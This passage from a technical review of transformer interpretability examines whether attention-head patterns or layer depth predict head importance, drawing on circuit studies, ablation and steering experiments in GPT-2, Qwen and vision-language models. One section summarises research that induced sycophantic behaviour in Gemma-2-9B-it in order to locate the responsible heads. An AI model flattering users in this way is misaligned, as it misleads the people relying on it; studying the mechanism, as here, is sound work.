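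To find such heads, they averaged each head's attention over all the tokens in each pair of sentences. For each sentence $s$, they then computed $v_s$, the average attention it receives from later sentences at least four places away. A head's score is the kurtosis of these values, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate. Its standard form is

$$K(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\left(\frac{v_s - \bar v}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

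where $n$ is the number of sentences, and $\bar v$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $v_s$. If one sentence in 100 receives extra attention and the other 99 receive equal amounts, $K$ is about 98. If half the sentences receive a high amount and half a low amount, $K$ is 1. The score thus measures how selective a head is, not which sentences it selects.

In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 48 layers of 40 heads, a head's kurtosis was fairly consistent between two halves of the problems (r = 0.67). High kurtosis was more common in late layers, so a fair test needs to compare high-kurtosis heads with other heads from the same layer.

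The link between this pattern and depth can vary even within one model. Bogdan and colleagues found no tendency for receiver heads to be in later layers when a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, solved mathematics problems. The follow-up post *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* reports that receiver heads in the same model were concentrated in later layers during legal reasoning. It also reports that attention was only weakly correlated with causal importance, but that result is about the importance of sentences rather than heads.

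Bogdan and colleagues ablated receiver heads, those with the highest kurtosis, in the Qwen model. As a layer-matched control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen other heads from each layer. The model attempted 32 mathematics problems 16 times each.

| Heads removed (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
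| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind did not significantly change accuracy. With 256 removed, accuracy differed by 3.9 points between the two groups, and the uncertainty in each group's accuracy was about 10 points either way. With 512 removed, the difference was a statistically significant 9.6 points (p = 0.02). It remained significant when Bogdan and colleagues left out attempts that ran out of space before reaching an answer.

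Because the control heads came from the same layers, this is better evidence for claim (a) than most of the surveys provide, but the effect is modest. Removing 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy by 36.4 points, while removing 512 less selective control heads lowered it by 26.8 points, about three-quarters as much.

The comparison may understate the difference a little. In some late layers, more than half the heads were among the top 512, leaving too few others to serve as controls. For those layers, Bogdan and colleagues used the heads with the lowest kurtosis, even if some were also receiver heads. In a layer where 24 of the 40 heads were receivers, the 24 controls had to include at least eight of them. Ablating these shared heads has the same effect in both conditions, which reduces the measured difference.

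The experiment also tests heads in groups, so it gives little reason to expect that any particular receiver head is important. It shows that selective attention is somewhat more common among heads that matter, at least when more than a quarter of the model's heads are missing. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the model can tolerate so many missing heads because a long chain of reasoning gives it many chances to correct its mistakes.

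*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studies much smaller models. The researchers looked for heads that increasingly attended to the words that settle an ambiguous word's meaning as the model got better at telling meanings apart. In a model with 14 million parameters, they zeroed such heads in layer 3 and compared them with other layer-3 heads whose attention had not changed in this way. Zeroing the chosen heads did more harm to the model's ability to distinguish meanings, so the heads' attention gave information about their importance that their layer could not. In a model with 410 million parameters, however, the effect was very small.

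## Circuit studies: heads that attend alike and act differently

Layer-matched ablations can show that some heads matter more than others in the same layers, but not why. To find out, researchers trace circuits, which are groups of heads that perform a task together, and work out what each head reads and which components read its output. A circuit study covers only a few heads, usually in one model, but it can show exactly how two heads with the same attention pattern differ.

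The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads.

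### Path patching

In activation patching, a change to one head's output spreads through every later component, so the result doesn't show which of them passed it on. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one connection at a time. To test whether a head $h$ directly affects a later component $r$, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and save every head's output from both runs.
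2. Run the original sentence again with $h$'s output taken from the other run. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, let the MLPs recompute, and record the input that $r$ would now receive, $r^*$.
3. Run the original sentence once more, replacing only $r$'s input with $r^*$. Everything after $r$ responds normally.

The strength of the connection is the average drop in the measure:

$$P(h \to r) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,m(x) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(r = r^*))\,\big]$$

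Here $r$ can be the final residual stream, or the queries, keys or values of a later head. Step 2 recomputes the MLPs, so an effect counted as "direct" can still pass through MLPs, but not through other heads.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first found the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the first layer.

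### The indirect-object circuit by layer

The table lists the circuit's heads in rough order of depth, using the example sentence.

| Heads | Name | Attend from | Attend to | What reads their output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | S-inhibition heads |
| L2H2, L4H11 | Previous-token heads | "went" | First "John" | Induction heads |
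| L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | S-inhibition heads |
| L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Final "to" | Second "John" | Name movers |
| L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | The output |
| L10H7, L11H10 | Negative name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | The output |
| L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Backup name movers | Final "to" | One or both names | The output, mainly if the name movers fail |

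The early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. The S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output.

The S-inhibition heads' outputs mostly carry information about the position of the first "John", not about the name itself. When Wang and colleagues reversed the position information, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" had the higher logit. Reversing the name information lowered the difference only to 1.77.

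The induction heads follow their usual pattern here and attend to "went", which is not a candidate answer. The S-inhibition heads then use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". The same attention pattern therefore supports copying in one task and locating a word in another, depending on which later heads use the output.

A strong induction pattern doesn't guarantee a place in the circuit. Of the five heads in GPT-2 small with the highest induction scores on random tokens, only L5H5 and L6H9 are among the four heads that Wang and colleagues found to strongly affect the S-inhibition heads' values. Depth could explain some of the exclusions, because no S-inhibition head can receive output from a head in layer 8 or later. L5H8 is in the circuit even though it puts less than 0.1 of its attention on "went".

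Heads with the same role also contribute unequally. The next table shows the circuit's logit difference when an entire group is missing and when only one head from the group remains.

| Group | All removed | Only this head kept | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.97 | L5H5 | 2.12 |
| Induction | 0.97 | L6H9 | 1.46 |
| S-inhibition | 0.24 | L7H9 | 0.92 |
| S-inhibition | 0.24 | L7H3 | 0.43 |

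L7H9 and L7H3 are in the same layer and have the same role, but keeping L7H9 restores more than three times as much as keeping L7H3. This counts against claim (b) in its strong form. Depth does limit what a head can do, since each head in the circuit must come before the heads that use its output. But it doesn't determine which heads do it, since the circuit uses only two of the 12 heads in layer 7 and two of the 12 in layer 8.

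### Name movers and negative name movers

The clearest comparison is between heads at the end of the circuit. Path patching to the output showed that L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 strongly raise the logit of "Mary" relative to "John". L10H7 and L11H10 also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit. Removing both from the circuit raises the logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07.

Wang and colleagues tested what each head does with a name by passing the vector at the name's token through the head's OV circuit and converting the result to logits. For the name movers, the name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they first reversed the sign of the OV circuit, and the name was then among the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

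L10H0 and L10H7 are in the same layer, so to first order their effects can differ only because of their attention patterns and OV circuits. Since both attend to "Mary", the opposite signs of their effects must come mainly from the OV circuits.

Claim (a) fails only partly here. A search for heads that attend to the right name would find both kinds, and both matter. But we can't tell from the pattern whether removing a head will help or harm the answer.

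Wang and colleagues (2022) speculated that models learn heads that work against the right answer to hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, gave a fuller explanation by studying L10H7 on ordinary web text. If the text is "All's fair in love and", earlier components may predict "love" again because it has already appeared. L10H7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the right word, "war", more likely.

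They tested the two halves of this account separately:

- **The OV circuit.** For 84.7% of the words and word pieces in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token makes that same token one of the ten whose logits L10H7 lowers most.
- **The QK circuit.** When the model is predicting a given token, L10H7 gives its highest attention score to an earlier copy of that token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. This test used simplified inputs that don't fully match the head's real ones.

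They then removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. Let $D_{CS}$ be the average change in the model's predictions after this edit, and $D_{MA}$ the change after mean-ablating the head's direct effect. Both are KL divergences, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

$$1 - \frac{D_{CS}}{D_{MA}} = 76.9\%$$

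L10H7 lowers the model's overall loss on ordinary text by suppressing repeated words. In the indirect-object task, the right answer repeats a word from the prompt, so the same mechanism does harm. The sign of the head's importance depends on the task, even though its weights and layer stay the same.

L10H7's attention also depends on its depth. It attends to whatever the model is already predicting, so earlier layers must first write a prediction into the residual stream. L10H7 and the name movers both attend to "Mary", but the name movers do so because the S-inhibition heads steer them away from "John", while L10H7 does so because the name movers have already promoted "Mary".

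The same heads have opposite effects when a prompt contradicts a fact. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) includes a study by Ortu, Jin and others of how models choose between a fact learned in training and a false statement in the prompt. In GPT-2 small, the name movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) and one of their backups (L10H10) favour the false statement, while the negative name movers (L10H7 and L11H10) favour the fact.

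Copy suppression offers a simple explanation. The false answer is in the prompt, so the name movers copy it and the negative heads suppress it. The negative heads can therefore favour the fact without storing any facts. This result comes from the same model and largely the same heads, so it shows that their roles extend to another task, but not that other models work the same way.

### How far the circuit results generalise

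Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, using only single-token names, places and objects. On this narrow set of sentences, the 26 heads reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference when the researchers mean-ablated all the others. This doesn't prove that the circuit is complete, because removing the same heads from a complete circuit and from the full model should have similar effects. A targeted search found sets of heads for which the two results differed by up to 3.09 logits, almost as much as the original logit difference, so the full model must have other ways to do the task.

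Small changes to the task also reveal behaviour the circuit doesn't explain. When the researchers added a sentence that repeated "Mary", the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, and the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reuses the task as a benchmark and reports that GPT-2 small was right only 79.7% of the time. Much of the gap between this and the 99.3% figure may come from the choice of measure, since the lower figure is based on predicting the right next token and the higher one compares only the two names.

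Attention patterns may be a less reliable way to find important heads in larger models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affect the answer, but not all of them attend to the two names. A search based on the name-mover pattern could therefore miss some of these heads.

As in the study of abstract rules, the researchers chose heads by their causal effects before examining their attention. Their examples therefore can't show how often heads with the same pattern have opposite effects across a whole model.

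### A large shift in attention with little effect

*Gotta Catch them all* is a more recent example in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-it. The model responded to 948 situations that put social pressure on it to agree with someone. For each situation, the researchers instructed it to play either a neutral person or one of three sycophantic characters, motivated by warmth, approval or fear of conflict. They recorded how these instructions changed the attention of 96 heads in six layers. They then zeroed heads and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities.

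L26H12 showed the largest shift in attention across the prompt for all three characters, yet removing it barely changed the model's output. The researchers conclude that the shift is a consequence of sycophantic information already in the residual stream, not a cause of the behaviour. L30H7 was the opposite case, since its importance showed up only in ablation and not in its attention.

However, attention was a useful guide to L22H10. The head moved about 0.22 more of its attention to the description of the character than it did for the neutral person, and ablating it had one of the strongest sycophancy-specific effects in its layer. A large attention shift may be a reason to test a head, but it isn't evidence that the head matters.

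The result for L26H12 is also weaker than it first appears. The paper supports it by referring to ablations of groups of heads, and it measures effects on the next token, whereas sycophancy develops over a whole reply. Removing heads one at a time can also understate their joint contribution. For example, zeroing L22H9 and L22H3 together changed the output 1.74 times as much as the sum of their separate effects. Other heads could also be compensating for L26H12 when it is removed.

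### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once. These heads had the largest positive direct effects on the answer, but removing them lowered the logit difference by only 5% because other heads took over. Of the heads that took over, the researchers selected the eight most influential that had no other role in the circuit and called them backup name movers.

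Four of the backups (L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10) closely resemble name movers even in the intact model. They attend similarly, and their outputs depend on that attention in a similar way, but they contribute little until the name movers are removed. L10H10 is in the same layer as the name mover L10H0, so neither depth nor the general form of attention explains why L10H0 is a main contributor and L10H10 is a backup.

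Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so that it learns to cope without them. McGrath and colleagues later made this explanation less likely by finding the same kind of compensation, which they named the Hydra effect, in models trained without dropout. They also found that ablating one attention layer usually affects only a few later layers, so the compensation tends to be local.

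McDougall and colleagues showed that some self-repair happens without backup heads. When the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they stop pulling its logit down. This change in L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads in the indirect-object task. Backup name movers contribute through a different mechanism.

### How compensation varies with depth

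Evidence from ordinary text came in 2024. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads in seven models, the largest of which was Llama-7B. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative value means that later components also got worse, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

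For each head, they averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Breakage was common in early layers, and self-repair was common in later ones. As a result, heads that make equal direct contributions can have very different measured importance, as in this invented example:

| Layer of head | Direct effect | Self-repair | Drop in logit when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
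| Early | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.80 |
| Late | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Last | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

An ablation would rank the early head as four times as important as the late one. Removing the early head does more damage partly because later components need its output, so the larger effect doesn't mean that the early head itself adds more to the answer. A map of ablation effects by layer therefore mixes what the heads contribute with how the rest of the model responds to losing them.

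Even heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although no later heads could compensate for them. Much of the explanation is the rescaling step before the final conversion to logits, called LayerNorm in many models. It divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's overall size. If removing a head shrinks the stream, the new factor $S'$ is smaller, and everything that remains becomes larger:

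$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling can offset about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they regard this as a rough indication.

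The amount of rescaling depends on the type of ablation. For L11H2 in Pythia-160M, zero ablation shrank the residual stream on all the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, while replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text shrank the stream on 91% of them. Part of what looks like compensation may therefore be a side effect of the ablation.

MLPs also help compensate for a missing head, because some neurons normally cancel part of the head's output and do so less when it is missing. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for at least a tenth of head L30H8's direct effect, although the neurons that compensate for a head can vary between prompts.

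Knowing a head's depth isn't enough to correct for self-repair, because the amount of self-repair varies between heads in the same layer and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the model overcompensates, and the right token's logit rises after the ablation. When Rushing and Nanda ablated L20H14 in Pythia-410M, they found no clear relationship between the head's direct effect on a token and the change in the logit.

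They argue that this problem usually doesn't invalidate circuit studies. A few heads tend to have much larger effects than the rest, so they still stand out after partial compensation, while borderline heads are easier to misclassify. But compensation can hide even the most important heads on a narrow task, as the near-complete recovery after the loss of the name movers shows. Rushing and Nanda measured only the repair of direct effects, so it remains unclear how much models compensate for losing heads that act through other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads.

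## Experiments that change attention patterns or layer order directly

An ordinary ablation removes a head's attention pattern and its output together, so it can't show which of the two the model was using. Researchers can separate them by changing where a head attends while leaving its weights and layer alone, as Crosbie and Shutova did when they blocked the attention of induction heads. Researchers can also freeze every attention pattern and remove only a head's output, or run whole layers in a different order.

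Some of the most detailed experiments of this kind use vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models cut an image into small patches and turn each patch into a token, so a head can attend to a patch just as it attends to a word. If the question is about a truck, a researcher can add up the attention a head gives to the patches showing the truck.

### Gaze heads

In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for attention heads that follow whichever part of an image the model is describing. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, whose language component has 36 layers of 32 heads each. They showed it strips of six comic panels and asked what was happening in each panel in turn. A head's gaze score is the share of its attention that goes to the panel being asked about, measured at the last token of the prompt and averaged over the six questions and 500 strips. The 100 heads with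 the highest scores were mostly in layers 20 to 28.

They then steered these heads by adding a very large number to the pre-softmax attention scores of the patches in one panel and subtracting it from those in the other five. The model answered a question about the whole strip, and a second language model judged which panel the answer described. Choosing a panel at random would match the target 16.7% of the time.

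| Heads steered | Answers that described the target panel |
|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| 100 heads with unusually high attention to the image for their layer | 69.0% |
| 100 heads with attention concentrated on a small part of the image | 60.2% |
| 100 random other heads from layers 20 to 35 | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

With only ten heads of each kind, the first three figures were 45.3%, 10.0% and 24.3%, and the three groups had almost no heads in common. So whether a head's attention moved with the question was a better guide for choosing heads to steer than how much attention the head gave to the image.

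The random heads came from roughly the right depth, but not in the same numbers from each layer. The result also depended on how the researchers sampled them. When they sampled from the half of the model's heads with the lowest gaze scores, steering succeeded 38.6% of the time, far above chance.

Gandikota and Bau also tested depth directly. They recorded how the residual stream changed when the model was instructed to read the comic in reverse, then left the instruction out of the prompt and added that change at one layer at a time. This made the model count panels from the right in layers 20 to 28 and had no effect in other layers. Information about reading direction can therefore change the answer only at certain depths, but those nine layers contain 288 heads, of which at most 100 are gaze heads.

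A later paper, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), suggests that the gaze score finds the heads for only one step of a longer process. The paper identifies 32 heads that read the relevant part of the image, and 23 of them are among the 100 published gaze heads. But only 3 of 18 heads for a different step, which the paper calls binding, are on that list, about as many as expected by chance. None of the paper's 16 "language heads" are on the list, although they come from almost the same layers as the 32 reading heads.

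### Visual retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a different attention score to choose which heads to remove. Their models had to find an object from a description and write the coordinates of a box around it. They scored each head by its attention to patches inside the correct box while the model was writing the answer, then zeroed the outputs of the top 20 heads.

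In Qwen3-VL-8B, zeroing 20 heads chosen by a score based only on attention cut accuracy on a standard set of photographs from 91.3% to 20.4%. Zeroing 20 random heads left it at 91.1%. The damaged models usually still wrote a valid box, but put it in the wrong place. The same heads also mattered for questions about colour, counting and spatial relations. This is an impressive result for such a score, but it doesn't separate the effect of pattern from that of layer, because all 20 heads are in layers 17 to 23. A random set of 20 would have only about four in those layers.

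The tokens from which attention was measured affected the results, but not consistently. When Park and colleagues scored heads by their attention from the description instead of the answer, removing the top 20 from Qwen3-VL-8B left accuracy at 51.1%, so this score had found less important heads than the answer-based score. With 50 heads removed, the two scores did about equally well. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the top five heads by attention from the description lowered accuracy more than removing the top five by attention from the answer.

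### Twelve ways to choose heads by attention

The two studies are hard to compare because they used different tasks, interventions and controls. Kadir and Sonntag put both kinds of head through the same tests in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*. Each published score combines three choices, and they tried every combination in Qwen3-VL-8B:

- **The question** asked about a position ("What is happening in the third panel from the left?") or about an object ("Find the truck").
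- **The tokens at which they measured attention** were the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the answer.
- **The images** were strips of comic panels or strips of photographs.

In each case, a head's score was its average attention to the target region:

$$M(h) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{i \in U_x}\Big[\sum_{j \in R_x} A_{ij}\Big]$$

Here $U_x$ is the set of tokens at which they measured attention on example $x$, and $R_x$ is the set of patches in the target region. The score averages first over those tokens and then over the examples. They took the top 100 heads each time, which gave 12 sets.

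All 12 sets contain heads that attend to the relevant part of an image, but the heads often differ between sets. Two random halves of the same data gave sets with 96 to 99 heads in common. Changing the images left a median of 84 in common, changing the question left 55, and changing the tokens left 49. A description such as "this head attends to the object in question" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which tokens the head attends from.

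### Blocking attention to the image

Kadir and Sonntag tested whether the model relied on a set of heads by blocking those heads from attending to image patches but not to text. The model answered multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about what a photograph showed. Kadir and Sonntag measured how much the blocking lowered the probability of the right answer, then subtracted the drop for the same option when the photograph showed something unrelated.

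For example, when the photograph showed the right answer, blocking one set lowered the probability from 0.995 to 0.883, a fall of 0.112. With the unrelated photograph, blocking the same set raised the probability by 0.013. The necessity score was therefore 0.112 + 0.013 = 0.125. The table gives the scores from the main run.

| Question | Tokens where attention was measured | Heads found with comics | Heads found with photographs |
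|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Last prompt token | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| Position | Answer | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| Position | Question | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Object | Last prompt token | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| Object | Answer | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Object | Question | 0.116 | 0.126 |

The top row uses the gaze-head method, and its heads were not necessary for this task. The bottom row has by far the largest scores. Kadir and Sonntag compared each set in that row with 250 layer-matched random sets, whose average scores were 0.002 and −0.001. None of the random sets had a score close to those in the bottom row, and that row's two results are the only ones that remain significant after correction for testing 12 sets.

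Because the random sets were layer-matched, this result counts strongly against the idea that a head's layer determines its importance. Depth may still contribute. When the researchers took the top three heads from every layer instead of the top 100 overall, the score for the photograph set in the bottom row fell from 0.126 to 0.046. But this also added heads with lower attention scores, so it doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

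The amount of attention heads give to images doesn't explain the result either. The researchers drew further control sets that matched the chosen heads in layer and, approximately, in overall attention to images. The sets in the bottom row still scored higher than all of these controls. The 100 heads with the most attention to images scored −0.002, even though each question-token set included 38 to 48 of them.

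However, Kadir and Sonntag measured general attention only at the last prompt token, which had also given poor results in the main experiment. They did not test the heads with the most total attention from the question tokens to the image. Their result rules out the claim that more attention means more importance no matter where it is measured, but total attention measured at better tokens might have been a more useful guide.

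Another experiment blocked attention to the image from only some tokens at a time, using the photograph set in the bottom row. Its results help explain why the tokens matter.

| Tokens from which the heads could not attend to the image | Necessity score |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.126 |
| The question and answer options | 0.140 |
| The patches of the image itself | −0.001 |
| The last token | 0.000 |

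These heads therefore have their effect at the question and the options. They probably copy information about the image into the residual stream there for later heads to carry to the last token, where the model answers. If so, a head that attends to the right object from the last token may be collecting information the model already has.

Which tokens are useful probably depends on the task. The models in Park and colleagues' experiment had to write a series of coordinates and may have needed to attend to the image again as they wrote, whereas the model here only had to choose a letter.

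Blocking heads could lower the score by disrupting the model generally. To check this, Kadir and Sonntag blocked several sets of heads likely to cause such disruption, including every head in three neighbouring layers and 400 heads chosen at random from the whole model. The scores for these sets ranged from −0.001 to 0.025.

In another test, with four photographs in a grid, they measured how much more probable the right answer was when they hid one of the wrong photographs from the heads than when they hid the right one. The largest possible difference was about 0.72. The measured difference was between 0.18 and 0.38 for every set of heads found from question or answer tokens, but at most 0.007 for every set found from the last token. Both conditions hide the same amount of image from the same heads, so the effects of general disruption should largely cancel out.

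So a qualified form of claim (a) holds: an attention pattern can be a good guide to importance, even among heads in the same layers, if the researcher measures it at the right tokens. The effect was modest, though. With 100 heads blocked from attending to the image, the model still gave the right answer a probability of 0.88 on average, presumably because more than a thousand other heads could still attend to it. The score also grew with the number of heads blocked, from 0.015 with the top 20 to 0.145 with the top 160 for the photograph set, so it is little evidence about any single head.

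The effect was smaller in two related models, 0.054 in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.029 in Qwen2-VL-7B, but still larger than for any of the 20 layer-matched sets. The best tokens for finding a set also differ between models. On a wider range of tasks, a set found from the last token scored 0.223 in Qwen3.5-9B, about as high as the sets found from question tokens. In four other models, similar last-token sets scored 0.024 or less.

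### Forcing attention onto one part of the image

The same 12 sets gave a very different result when Kadir and Sonntag steered the chosen heads. They showed the model a grid of four photographs and forced those heads to attend to one photograph. The steering score was the probability of the right answer when the heads attended to the right photograph, minus its probability when they attended to a wrong one.

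The chosen sets scored between −0.303 and 0.173, and none did significantly better than its layer-matched controls. The photograph set with the highest necessity score had a steering score of 0.148, while its controls averaged 0.147. Individual control sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84. Even among 20 sets with the same number of heads in each layer, scores differed by as much as 1.1.

Neither layer nor the amount of image attention explains this variation. Differences in how much attention the random heads normally gave to images accounted for about 3% of it. The likely reason is the strength of the steering. Adding $\beta$ to an attention score multiplies that token's weight by $e^\beta$ before the softmax makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose two heads normally divide their attention as follows:

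| | Normal share on target photograph | Share on other photographs | Share on text | Share on target at $\beta = 3$ | Share on target at $\beta = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Head that attends to images** | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| **Head that mostly attends to text** | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

Kadir and Sonntag used a strength of 10,000, the default in the gaze-head code. At that strength, both heads put all their attention on the target, so the difference between their normal patterns disappears. The forced heads also stop attending to text, which may interfere with whatever they usually do.

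In effect, the experiment compares sets of heads in the same layers with almost the same forced attention, but their steering scores differ enormously. The differences must come largely from what the heads write when they attend to the target, what later components do with that output, and what the model loses when these heads stop attending to text. This is good evidence for claim (c).

A weaker push preserves more of each head's own pattern, and a small pilot suggests that the choice of heads matters with a weaker push. At $\beta = 3$, the two sets with the highest necessity scores had steering scores of 0.869 and 0.789, while their controls averaged −0.103 and 0.204. Each set scored higher than all five of its controls, but five controls are too few to confirm that the choice of heads matters.

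These findings make the 83.1% success rate for gaze heads harder to interpret, but they don't overturn it, because Kadir and Sonntag used grids of photographs instead of comic strips. If random sets vary this much, comparing the gaze heads with only one doesn't show how unusual they are. Gandikota and Bau did repeat the test with other numbers of heads, and random heads from layers 20 to 35 failed to steer the answer in those tests too, which supports their result.

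### Freezing later attention patterns

Editing a head's attention pattern shows what depends on where that head attends. To measure how much of a head's effect depends on changing where *later* heads attend, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) describe pattern-preserving ablation in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*. They set one head's output to zero while every other head keeps its attention pattern from a normal run.

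Later heads still attend to the same tokens, but the value vectors they collect can change. In the terms of Elhage and colleagues, the ablated head can still affect later heads through V-composition, but not through Q- or K-composition. If an ordinary ablation, which also lets later attention patterns change, has a larger effect, some of the head's importance comes from its influence on where later heads attend.

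The two methods can give completely different results. In the earlier invented example, removing head P caused a drop of 3.5 logits because the induction head that relied on it no longer attended to the right token. If the patterns were frozen, the induction head would keep 0.8 of its attention on that token, and removing P would cause no drop.

Aoyama and Wilcox report that the two methods gave similar results. This suggests that the heads they studied affected the outcome mostly through the information they wrote, and only slightly by redirecting later heads. But they don't give figures for the agreement, and some of it was inevitable because one of their models had only one layer, so there were no later attention patterns to freeze.

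The researchers also evaluated the models in an unusual way, by measuring how well each model's word probabilities predicted human reading times. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict. A head that redirects later attention might matter a great deal for copying a sequence but very little for predicting reading times.

Aoyama and Wilcox also tested whether a head's induction score predicted the effect of ablating it. In one version of Pythia-70M, which has 48 heads, the correlation was 0.70 for one set of reading times. Removing heads with stronger induction patterns tended to make the model's predictions more like human reading. The correlation on the same reading times was also positive in two larger Pythia models (0.61 and 0.43), but it was much weaker on the other three sets of reading times and often negative in small GPT-2 models. None of the correlations was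 statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

They then tried to prevent certain attention patterns from forming. While training two-layer models, they penalized attention to the tokens that an induction head would attend to. The models developed almost no induction pattern and made less use of earlier text. Penalizing attention between grammatically related words lowered scores on a grammar test, and a stronger penalty lowered them further.

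These models seem to need such patterns to develop the abilities in the usual way. However, a penalty that acts throughout training can also change what heads write and what the MLPs learn, so it can't show how important any particular head would have been.

### Skipping, swapping and reordering layers

Moving a whole layer is the closest thing to changing a head's layer alone. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in trained models, without retraining them. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage, while changes to the middle layers did little.

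Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made larger changes in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They skipped several middle layers, ran them in reverse or random order, or ran them in parallel on the same input. Performance usually declined gradually, although mathematical and reasoning tasks were more sensitive to layer order than other tasks. Replacing the middle layers with copies of a single middle layer did much more damage than skipping them.

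Together, these results suggest that a middle layer's exact index matters less than what the layer does. Swapping two neighbouring middle layers does not do the serious damage we would expect if the index were decisive. Copies of one middle layer cannot replace the rest, which suggests that the middle layers do not all do the same work. The fragility of the first and last layers shows that broad differences in depth still matter.

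In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that skipping a layer in the second half of a model changed later computations and the final predictions much less than skipping one in the first half. Part of this difference is expected, since fewer components follow a later layer.

The circuits in GPT-2 small show why a model might still work after two adjacent layers are swapped. Its previous-token heads L2H2 and L4H11 feed induction heads in layers 5 and 6. If layers 4 and 5 changed places, L5H5 could no longer read from L4H11 but could still read from L2H2, and L6H9 could still read from both. The swap breaks only the connections between those two layers, and other heads may carry the same information.

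None of these experiments isolates the layer position of a single head. Researchers move whole layers partly because they are simple to reorder, since each layer takes in the residual stream and adds a result to it. Moving one head means separating its weights from those of its neighbours and deciding how to rescale its new input. The researchers also wanted to learn how models use depth, for which the layer is the natural unit.

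Swapping two layers with 32 heads each moves 64 heads and two MLPs at once, so a fall in accuracy can't be traced to any one of them. The moved heads also receive a different residual stream, which changes their queries, keys and values. The swap may therefore change which tokens the heads attend to and what information they write, as well as their layer.

A cleaner experiment would save a head's output in its usual layer but add it to the stream several layers later. The head's pattern and output would stay the same, and only the layers in between would run without its contribution. In the invented example, delaying the output of head P in layer 2 until after the induction head in layer 5 would cause the same 3.5-logit drop as removing P.

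## How to identify important heads in light of this evidence

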